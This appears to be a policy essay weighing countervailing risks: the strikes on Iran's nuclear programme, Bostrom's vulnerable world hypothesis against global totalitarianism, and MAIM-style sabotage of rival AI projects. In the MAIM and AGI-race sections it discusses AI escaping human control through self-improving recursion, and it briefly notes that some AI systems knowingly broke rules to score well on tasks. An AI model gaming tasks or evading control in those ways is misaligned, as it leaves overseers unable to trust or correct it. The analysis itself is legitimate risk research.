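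Each side blames the other for the gap. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran says that it cannot discuss inspections while the American president is threatening to bomb its nuclear sites again. Its ambassador to the IAEA said that holding Iran responsible meant blaming the victim, according to Iran's state broadcaster (Press TV, 2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*). Iran could let the inspectors back in today, so it bears much of the responsibility. But it was admitting them until the attack, and anyone planning a strike should expect the target to shut inspectors out.

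### Whether the strikes on Iran lowered the risk

Supporters of the strikes point to how much Iran lost. In *How to Crush Iran's Nuclear Threat for Good*, Stricker (2026) estimates that Iran was about six months from a working bomb before June 2025. She argues that the attacks created severe bottlenecks by destroying enrichment plants, weapons research sites, equipment and documents, and by killing experts. Critics of the war accept part of this. The Arms Control Association agrees that the 2025 strikes destroyed Iran's known centrifuge factories, and CSIS found that Iran had made no significant effort to repair its main nuclear sites by February 2026.

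The length of the delay depends on what Iran tries to build. Replacing its enrichment industry, which it would need for a large arsenal, could take many years. But a small hidden plant could finish enriching the uranium Iran already has, which could be enough for several bombs. This may partly explain why early estimates differed so much. After the 2025 strikes, a leaked American intelligence report suggested a delay of only a few months, while Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, described far greater damage (Washington Institute).

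Opponents argue that the attacks increased the long-run danger. Gerami writes that two campaigns have made the uranium harder to find, and that damaged sites without inspectors make secret work easier to hide. The IAEA has not been able to track Iran's production of centrifuges since 2021, so Iran could have some in storage. Iran also has an unfinished site near Natanz, known as Pickaxe, that may be deeper than Fordow. If the government collapsed, someone might steal the uranium, or unemployed scientists might sell their knowledge abroad.

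Iran's leaders also have a stronger reason to want a bomb than before. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) examines Iran's strategy of staying close to a bomb without building one. This may have made the United States more cautious at first, but it eventually invited an attack. Iranian leaders could conclude either that they should have built a bomb or that they should never have come close to one. The attack also killed Khamenei, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, though outsiders disagreed about how much the ruling restrained Iran.

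The attacks on Iran may influence whether other countries seek nuclear weapons. Saudi Arabia's crown prince has said that his country would have to get a bomb if Iran did. Global Security Review's *The Iran War and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) suggests that Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Egypt might develop civilian programmes that shorten the path to a weapon. This is still a forecast, and Iran's experience could equally persuade them that a half-finished programme makes a country less safe.

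Bombing may also need repeating. Eisenstadt, an analyst at the Washington Institute, expected Iran to rebuild in hidden or deeply buried sites, which might make further attacks necessary for years. Each round would add to the risk of a large war. If each had a 20% chance of starting one, the chance of at least one large war over four rounds would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. The second round against Iran came eight months after the first and became a regional war.

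Suppose that the strikes cut Iran's chance of success, if it tried to build a bomb, from 90% to 60%. They would then have lowered the overall chance of an Iranian bomb only if they left Iran's leaders less than 1.5 times as likely to try as before. Supporters of the strikes think that Iran was heading for a bomb anyway, so the chance of its trying could not have risen much. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* gives some evidence for this, concluding that Iran was quietly advancing its weapons work in 2024. But it describes this as moving closer to a bomb while stopping short of a dash for one, and until mid-2024 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not doing the key work needed to build a testable device.

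Bombing therefore seems to delay nuclear programmes, though it is uncertain for how long. An increase in long-run risk is plausible but unproven.

| Evidence | Would suggest a lower risk | Would suggest a higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| A full count of the 60% uranium | Nearly all of it is at the bombed sites | Canisters are missing or at a secret site |
| Visits to the Isfahan plant and Pickaxe | No working centrifuges | Centrifuges running or ready to run |
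| Iranian documents and witnesses | Plans for a bomb before June 2025, dropped afterwards | An order to build a bomb after the attacks |
| Choices by neighbouring states | No new enrichment programmes | New programmes that cite the war |

The first two kinds of evidence require inspectors, whom Iran is keeping out. Satellites can show that Iran has not rebuilt Natanz or Fordow, but the images would look the same whether Iran had given up its programme or continued it in secret. Inspectors did not discover how far Iraq's secret programme had come until ten years after the attack on Osirak, when Iraq had lost the Gulf War.

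## Worldwide surveillance against dangerous technology

Governments can find most nuclear programmes because making a bomb takes reactors or enrichment plants and years of work by many people. If people could easily make an equally deadly weapon at home, governments would have no such plants to find or bomb, and might have to watch everybody. The target risk is that somebody uses such a technology to devastate civilisation. The countervailing risk is that worldwide surveillance and a world government would support a tyranny that nobody could remove. In Graham and Wiener's scheme this is a risk substitution, because the same people would face a different kind of harm.

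### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly white balls (beneficial inventions) and some grey ones (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than careful policy.

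Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear physics. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he could not know how hard it would be to make a bomb. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom imagines that it had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could have closed every physics department, but somebody would have leaked or rediscovered the secret, and nobody could have collected all the glass and metal in the world.

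The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from committing a terrible crime.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
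- People and governments have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, now about 1.2 billion, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Either would be a global catastrophe, though humanity could recover. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

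He sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment destroys the Earth | More careful study beforehand |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes too easy | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb at home | Watching everyone, in every country |
| 2a | Powerful states gain from using a terrible weapon | Whoever strikes first can destroy the enemy's arsenal safely | Strong global governance |
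| 2b | Many people each gain from doing a little damage | Ordinary emissions warm the planet by 15°C | Strong global governance, sometimes with closer policing |

### The case for watching everyone

Bostrom first considers less drastic remedies. Stopping all invention is unrealistic, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Delaying the most dangerous inventions would give people more time to develop defences, but it would not help if they never developed adequate ones.

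Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people who want to cause mass destruction would cut the Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive a black ball would be. It might let one person kill anywhere from a million people to everyone on Earth, and he treats each power of ten in that range as about equally likely. The range covers about four powers of ten, and halving the number of attackers is a change of only 0.3 of a power of ten (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3), so it would prevent devastation in roughly 0.3 ÷ 4, or 7.5%, of cases.

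The remaining option is policing, which Bostrom illustrates with a scenario he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a camera and microphone device around the neck that records all the time, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Software blurs intimate body parts and hides names unless an investigator needs them. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output. For 8 billion people, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 figure is an illustration, and he does not break it down into equipment and staff.

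The system would have to be extremely reliable. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean at least 8,000 people worldwide. If all of them tried to attack and the tags stopped 99.9%, eight would still succeed. Civilisation could survive the loss of eight cities, but a single release of a deadly enough virus could kill billions. False alarms would also be a problem. If the software wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000 each year, officers would investigate 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every real plotter.

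A plotter could evade surveillance by working in a country that refused to adopt it. Bostrom therefore argues that some vulnerabilities require both effective policing and a global authority or dominant superpower that could force every state to take part. Domestic surveillance would do little to stop wars between states and might make them worse, since governments with more control over their people can raise larger armies.

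The system would also take many years to build, but a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. One possibility is to build it in advance and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", and that somebody might activate the system to impose totalitarian rule.

### Why past totalitarian states ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether a totalitarian regime could last. A totalitarian government tries to remake its people and control nearly every part of their lives, whereas an ordinary dictatorship mainly wants to stay in power. By the estimates Caplan cites, the Soviet Union killed about 20 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and Maoist China 65 million.

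None of these regimes stayed totalitarian for even a century, but Caplan doubts that their own failures brought them down. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao starved millions of people, and living conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. He blames three other weaknesses.

Outside rivals defeated Nazi Germany. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and might have ruled for life if he had not started a war he could not win. The Soviet Union and China changed when new leaders took over. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, but Nikita Khrushchev then released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy. The third weakness was doubt within the elite. Senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and eventually the Soviet leadership chose a reformer, Mikhail Gorbachev.

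A regime could protect its future leaders from doubt by cutting itself off from the outside world, as Albania did and North Korea does. But it would then fall behind other countries and might become too weak to defend itself. A totalitarian world government could stagnate without this risk, because there would be no rival countries to threaten it and no freer ones to make its leaders doubt the system.

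Caplan also worries about some future technologies. Extending leaders' lives would postpone the problem of succession, perhaps forever. Brain scans or genetic tests could keep sceptics out of the ruling party. But he thinks better surveillance of the public would add little to a regime's lifespan, because it would not reveal officials' private doubts. He adds that the Soviet Union after Stalin needed to jail only a few thousand dissidents a year to keep its people afraid.

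If Caplan is right, the world government in Bostrom's remedy is more dangerous than the freedom tags, because a surveillance state with free neighbours would still have most of the weaknesses that ended earlier tyrannies.

### Comparing the two risks

Caplan gave his personal guesses at the probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000.

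| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Everything considered | 5% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

On these figures, moving from today's number of countries to a single one would raise the risk of tyranny by 24.9 percentage points. If the tyranny and the catastrophe were equally bad, a world government would pass the net-risk test only if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by at least as much over the same 1,000 years. A constant risk of 1 in 3,500 per year adds up to about 24.9% over that period. Someone who thinks dangerous technology poses a larger annual risk, and that a world government would eliminate it, should therefore favour a world government.

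The assumption of equal harm is doubtful, though, because people might recover from the devastation Bostrom describes in much less than 1,000 years. If the tyranny were more than about four times as bad as the catastrophe, a world government would fail the test even if it prevented a catastrophe that was otherwise certain. If the technology could cause extinction, the result depends on how one weighs tyranny against extinction.

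Caplan's 25% may also be too high for what Bostrom proposes. Bostrom wants an authority that can suppress only what nearly everybody condemns and settle only the most dangerous disputes, and it need not abolish countries. Caplan would answer that limited authorities expand their powers, and he describes how a global environmental agency could gradually take over much of its members' economic policy.

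Bostrom does not say which risk is greater. He argues that the more likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true, the stronger the case for surveillance and global governance. Engineers could reduce the danger of abuse by requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone could see the recordings. He adds that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. He writes that even an overall increase in the risk of tyranny might be worth accepting.

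Much of the criticism concerns whether a black ball is likely enough to justify these measures. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological development need not continue. A commenter on another critique there, *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, defends Bostrom by pointing out that he claims only that mass surveillance would be necessary if a single misuse of some biotechnology could kill billions. That is a fair reading, but it means that his argument cannot justify universal surveillance until someone shows that such a technology is reasonably likely.

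Caplan fears that exaggerated predictions of doom could become the excuse for a world government, though he accepts a small risk of tyranny if humanity really is doomed without drastic action. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, Hughes (2008) responds to this sort of worry by arguing that anarchy has risks too. But totalitarian governments are bad at noticing disasters, because their officials are afraid to report bad news. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A world tyranny could therefore make some of the catastrophes it was meant to prevent more likely.

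### What AI has made cheaper

Much of the technology that Bostrom described is now easier to build. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) says that mass surveillance takes far less money and labour than it used to, because software can now collect data and identify people automatically. In experiments reported in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, identified the writers of anonymous posts. Investigators could already do this by hand, but it was slow and expensive. The paper advises websites to assume that somebody can now link users' pseudonyms to their real names on a large scale.

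Much of the data needed for such surveillance already exists. The American government can buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, according to Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026). The AI company Anthropic warned that AI can combine these scattered records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life.

Anthropic had barred the US Department of War from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the department asked AI companies for unrestricted access. When Anthropic refused to drop its terms, the department classified it as a "supply chain risk", and the company sued, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the civil liberties group ACLU (2026) argued that AI surveillance tools can invade privacy, discourage free speech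 and make discriminatory profiling easier. The dispute does not prove that the department planned to spy on the public. But the harms in the brief could occur in a democracy, and they count against surveillance even if it never leads to anything like a world tyranny.

AI could also end rulers' dependence on police and soldiers, who can refuse orders or join a revolt. Caplan gave this weakness little attention. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that automated forces would weaken this check on rulers, and that a government with advanced AI might predict and stop protests before they had any effect. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* similarly argues that once AI has replaced officials, nobody will be left to refuse or delay an illegal order.

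These developments weaken two of Caplan's more reassuring arguments. He thought surveillance could not expose secret sceptics in the ruling party, but software that analyses everything officials write and say might find many of them. He also thought no country could keep a breakthrough to itself long enough to dominate the world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a country or company could turn a temporary lead in AI into permanent dominance, and that in the extreme case one person could hold almost all power. If this forecast is right, a world tyranny could arise without anyone first agreeing to a world government.

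### Whether a tyranny could be permanent

A permanent world tyranny would be an existential catastrophe under the usual definition, since humanity would survive but lose most of what it could have achieved. *Singleton*, an essay on world government, counts a stable tyranny with mass surveillance as an existential risk for this reason. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, but the regime in his estimates needs to last only 1,000 years. If people then regained their freedom and rebuilt, the tyranny would have been a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

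*Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?* argues that human rulers are unlikely to keep power forever. Their descendants would have different abilities and wishes, and evolution would slowly change both the rulers and the people they ruled. The argument is convincing for a regime that relies on a family or a party, though such a regime might still last for thousands of generations. The paper allows one exception, a regime run by AI systems that do not change. Permanent tyranny therefore seems much more plausible with advanced AI than without it.

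### Narrower controls

A government can guard against some dangerous technologies without watching everyone. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a DNA synthesis machine. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of people who work with dangerous material, and governments could track key equipment. For AI, the equivalent would be monitoring advanced chips and data centres.

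These measures affect far fewer people than freedom tags, but they conflict with Caplan's general advice to leave new technology to individuals and watch governments closely. His advice suits genetic tests for parents better than machines that could make a deadly virus. For such machines, narrow controls come closest to a risk-superior option, since they reduce the danger while giving officials little power over everyone else.

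Bostrom warns that narrower controls, such as rules about DNA synthesis machines, would cover only some of the possible dangers, and perhaps only for a time. They would fail completely against a weapon made of glass, metal and a battery. But nobody has found a weapon like that, and a government can loosen a rule about DNA synthesis machines much more easily than it can dismantle a system that watches everyone, especially if the people running the system want to keep it.

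## Sabotage and military strikes against AI projects

A government can monitor the AI chips and data centres on its own territory, but it has no authority over a project in a rival country. If it thinks that project is dangerous enough, it may consider sabotaging or even bombing it. The target risk is that the rival builds superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and then either loses control of it or uses it to dominate everyone else. The countervailing risk is a war between nuclear powers. No AI project has been attacked in the way the Osirak reactor was, so the debate relies mostly on theory and comparisons with nuclear weapons.

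### Two reasons to attack

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) say that loss of control is most likely to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. Suppose an AI does research 100 times as fast as a person and a company runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. People could not follow work at that pace, and they could not go back to a safer version after losing control. Hendrycks and colleagues think that anyone who started a full-speed recursion would probably lose control of it.

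It remains uncertain whether a superintelligence would have goals that conflict with human ones, and experts disagree about it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. The paper adds that some AI systems have already knowingly broken rules to score well on a task.

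The other fear is domination by whoever builds superintelligence first. A country with superintelligence might invent weapons far faster than its rivals. If it learned to find every submarine and mobile launcher that carried a rival's nuclear missiles, or to shoot down all the missiles, the rival could no longer deter an attack. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon is sceptical, arguing that rivals could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

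In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that one country would get far enough ahead. When they wrote, China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal American models. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that a recursion could turn a short lead into a huge one. If research became ten times as fast, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old pace.

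Rivals have a reason to attack an AI project whether they fear that it will let another country dominate them or that its developers will lose control of it. In Graham and Wiener's scheme, risking nuclear war to prevent a loss of control is a risk substitution, because both threaten almost everyone. Risking nuclear war to prevent domination is closer to a risk transformation, because domination would mainly harm the countries that lost the race, while the war could also starve people in countries that were not competing.

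### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors propose deterring bids for dominance through AI with a strategy they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid, starting with mild measures and moving to harsher ones only if those failed.

| Step | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on AI companies and their staff |
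| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model or secretly spoiling its training |
| Open cyberattack | Disrupting data centres or their power supply |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or power plants |
| Wider conflict | Attacking many data centres, or threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because a large AI project is so hard to protect. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could strike during construction.

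The name MAIM recalls Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim would retaliate. But MAD relies on the threat of punishment, whereas MAIM relies mainly on the threat of making a country's AI project fail. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme and call both pre-emption, although most MAIM attacks would be preventive strikes.

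Hendrycks and colleagues list several conditions that would help keep such a stand-off stable:

- Each side knows which projects would provoke the other and how the other would respond.
- Governments keep large stocks of AI chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, who might ignore the threat.
- Companies build their largest data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
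- Neither side tries to make its data centres invulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar bargain in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences.
- Inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a site followed the rules, which would protect company secrets.

They do not expect the stand-off to last for decades. Its purpose is to gain time until countries can verify each other's AI work and develop the technology more safely.

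### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Wildeford and Delaney identify seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, and argue that MAIM lacks some of them and may lack the others.

| Nuclear deterrence | AI |
|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is an unmistakable red line | No single step towards superintelligence is as clear |
| Each side can see an attack coming | A country might hide its project, and outsiders might misjudge it |
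| The victim knows who attacked | AI could help attackers disguise themselves |
| Enough weapons survive to strike back | Nobody knows whether this would be true |
| Retaliation would almost certainly succeed | Sabotage might fail, or the company might rebuild |
| Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves | An advanced AI might escape human control |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments think in these terms yet |

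Hendrycks and Khoja reply that much of this criticism applies the wrong standard. A country that disables a rival's project in advance does not need weapons that can survive a first strike. The victim doesn't need to know who was responsible either, because fear of sabotage can discourage a project whoever the saboteur is.

They are right about what it takes to deter a project, but anonymous sabotage could still start a war if the victim blamed the wrong country. Clear red lines and good information also matter more under MAIM than under MAD, because a nuclear power can wait until missiles are in the air before it retaliates, while a government under MAIM has to judge, before any harm has occurred, whether a rival's research has become intolerable.

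### How sabotage could lead to nuclear war

A country might cross a red line without realising it. Hendrycks and colleagues would draw the line at an intelligence recursion. David Abecassis gives his own view in *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of superintelligence. He thinks this line is dangerously late, because a company might go from ordinary automated programming to a decisive advantage very quickly. Companies also automate their research gradually, so a rival may never be able to point to a moment when they crossed the line. A country might cross an earlier line by accident, because a model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, and developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do.

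Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most forecasts, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that the United States might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The generals have never said exactly how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

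A national blackout, however, is immediately obvious to everyone, whereas engineers might disagree about whether their own company's research was fully automated, and foreign spies would know less than the engineers. Rendall and colleagues think that AI coding agents may already have brought the world to the early stages of self-reinforcing AI progress. If so, Abecassis's worry about gradual change is no longer hypothetical.

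In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes how governments could misjudge a rival's progress. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. They might also miss a real breakthrough, because a better algorithm can matter as much as chips and data centres but is harder to detect. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that had cost much less than its American competitors. The work may also be spread across many laboratories, which makes it harder to monitor. A government that spies on laboratories to judge their progress could use the same access to steal their secrets.

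False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones, even with good spies. Suppose that one large AI project in 50 is a real bid for dominance, and that a spy agency recognises 90% of the real bids but also mistakes 5% of ordinary projects for bids. For every 1,000 projects, it would correctly identify 18 bids and raise 49 false alarms. If several governments were watching, the one most inclined to attack would decide for all of them, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

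Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposal would improve information by encouraging inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but needs a credible threat to get inspections. The argument is not entirely circular, since intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI companies and could start from what they know. But agreeing to inspections would also show a rival where to strike. Iran's main nuclear sites had been under international inspection before they were bombed in 2025.

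The fear of losing could make both sides less patient. Arnold imagines a government reasoning that it should attack first, because its rival will attack once the rival believes the government is close to superintelligence. Each side can predict that the other will think this way, which gives both another reason to hurry. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models, but they blame the race itself rather than MAIM.

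Any attack on American or Chinese data centres would be an attack on a nuclear power. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore decide that American domination was a smaller risk than nuclear war, and do nothing. In that case MAIM would fail to deter the United States. It would be worse if American leaders wrongly assumed that China was bluffing.

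Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the same American warning to show that vague threats work. But if the warning protects the power grid, it may also protect the power plants that supply data centres, and those plants are among the targets in the MAIM plan. Some of MAIM's threats become less believable as nuclear threats get better at deterring cyberattacks.

They also argue that the country seeking total dominance is the real aggressor, and that opinion will come to accept sabotage as self-defence, just as it came to accept mutual assured destruction (MAD), which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Opinion may well change, but whether a strike leads to war depends on how the country that was hit sees it. A government that has just lost a data centre is unlikely to accept that it was the aggressor.

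### If sabotage only causes delay

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could stop a determined country. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could restore an earlier saved version. The Stuxnet computer worm, which secretly damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept making progress.

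RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised a related objection to the proposal in a commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may prefer to carry on and hope that the sabotage fails. To deter it, a rival would have to threaten something worse than losing the programme. Abecassis fears that this would push countries towards the last step of the MAIM ladder, where they threaten targets unrelated to AI.

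Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could help even if it didn't stop a project completely. A country that expected sabotage would have to spend money on protection instead of research. It might also choose safer methods if it knew the riskiest ones were the most likely to provoke an attack.

The RAND objection also leaves out what a country might gain by stopping. If its rival stopped too, the country would no longer have to fear being dominated by that rival or destroyed in an accident the rival caused, which could be worth far more than an AI programme. A country gets this benefit only if it can check that the rival has stopped. MAIM therefore works best where threats are least needed, between countries that can already verify each other's promises.

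### How likely a preventive attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion in the most detailed study of this question, a RAND working paper titled *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They identified the conditions that push states towards preventive war and applied them to three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms.

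Burdette and Demelash also found that a state was relatively more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from getting one. MAIM concentrates on the second case, in which a country that is behind attacks the leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the more dangerous time may come after the first country builds AGI, when it has to decide whether to let others catch up.

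In one partial precedent, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues note that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed such an attack. One case is weak evidence, and a country with superintelligence might expect a much easier victory than the United States could have then.

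Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a government would attack. Superintelligence does not yet exist, so many politicians are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not work, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But they also cite the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept a change in the balance of power. A government would be most tempted to attack if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes a crisis more likely, because its factories produce a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island.

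Most of these reasons for calm could disappear if leaders began to take superintelligence seriously. A discussion in the newsletter Import AI of RAND's later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, raises the question of whether experts should tell policymakers how much powerful AI could change the world, since leaders who believed them might be more willing to attack. Keeping leaders ignorant would be a poor solution, because they would also neglect the risk of losing control of AI.

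China's leaders may be slower to become alarmed. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reports that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem sceptical that today's type of AI will lead to superintelligence. This scepticism makes a Chinese attack less likely for now, but it also makes China less likely to notice a real bid for dominance in time, so its leaders might become alarmed suddenly.

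In March 2026, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf during its war with the United States and Israel. Wildeford and Delaney had written that the world considered missile strikes on data centres unacceptable, and now that one has happened, it may be easier to imagine another. But the attack is weak evidence about MAIM, because Iran was already at war and the Gulf states have no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

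### The "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses game theory to argue that even a terrible shared danger would not make both sides careful in a race to build AGI. People often assume that it would, as it does with nuclear weapons.

In his model, two countries compete to deploy AGI first. The first to do so pays the cost of building it, I. With probability p the AI is safe, and the country gains a prize worth V. Otherwise, the AI causes a catastrophe that costs each country D. In the simplest version, the winner takes the whole prize. The expected results are

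first country: pV − (1 − p)D − I

second country: −(1 − p)D

The expected damage, (1 − p)D, is the same on both lines because the catastrophe would hit both countries, so it cancels out when a country compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever pV is greater than I, however large D is.

For a nuclear first strike, by comparison, let p be the chance that the strike destroys all the enemy's weapons, and D the damage from retaliation if it does not. A country that waits in a nuclear stand-off stays safe, so its result is zero rather than −(1 − p)D. The damage no longer cancels out, and a strike is worthwhile only if V exceeds (I + (1 − p)D)/p. This threshold rises with D, which is why the fear of retaliation deters a first strike.

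The same formula gives the point at which deploying AGI would be worthwhile for a country with no rival. The table assumes that AGI costs $1 trillion to build and has an 80% chance of being safe.

| Damage to each country from a catastrophe | Prize needed to make a country race | Prize needed to make deployment worth the risk |
|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $3.75 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $26.25 trillion |
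| $1,000 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $251.25 trillion |

Tan calls the gap between the last two columns the "suicide region". If the prize falls inside it, each country deploys AGI even though it expects a loss, because it expects a larger loss if its rival deploys first. A worse catastrophe makes this region larger and does not slow the race.

The result depends on some strong assumptions, most importantly that if one country waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous AI anyway. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* allows for the possibility that both countries hold back. As Tan describes it, cooperation can be stable if the harm from unsafe AI is greater than the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way.

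Racing also makes sense only if the winner takes nearly everything. If the second country received a quarter of the prize, the prize needed to make a country race would double to $2.5 trillion. If the countries split it equally, neither would gain anything by hurrying. In the example with $100 trillion of damage, the second country would need about 49% of the prize for its rival to wait to deploy until the benefits outweighed the risks to both. Tan suggests a treaty to share the profits of AGI, but it is hard to see how countries could share military dominance this way.

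Finally, the basic model assumes that both countries would build equally safe AI. If each believed that its own was safer, a worse catastrophe would make both race harder. Suppose a country thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. If a catastrophe would cost it $100 trillion, going first would appear to reduce its expected damage by $10 trillion. It would be willing to spend $1 trillion on AGI even if the AI had no other value. Both countries could reason this way, although at most one could be right that its own AI was safer.

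In Tan's model, neither country can attack the other. If they could, the size of the catastrophe would matter again, because a successful attack, unlike winning the race, could prevent it. The more a government feared superintelligence, the more tempted it would be to attack. The model therefore shows that fear may not produce caution, but it does not show that fear has no effect on a race.

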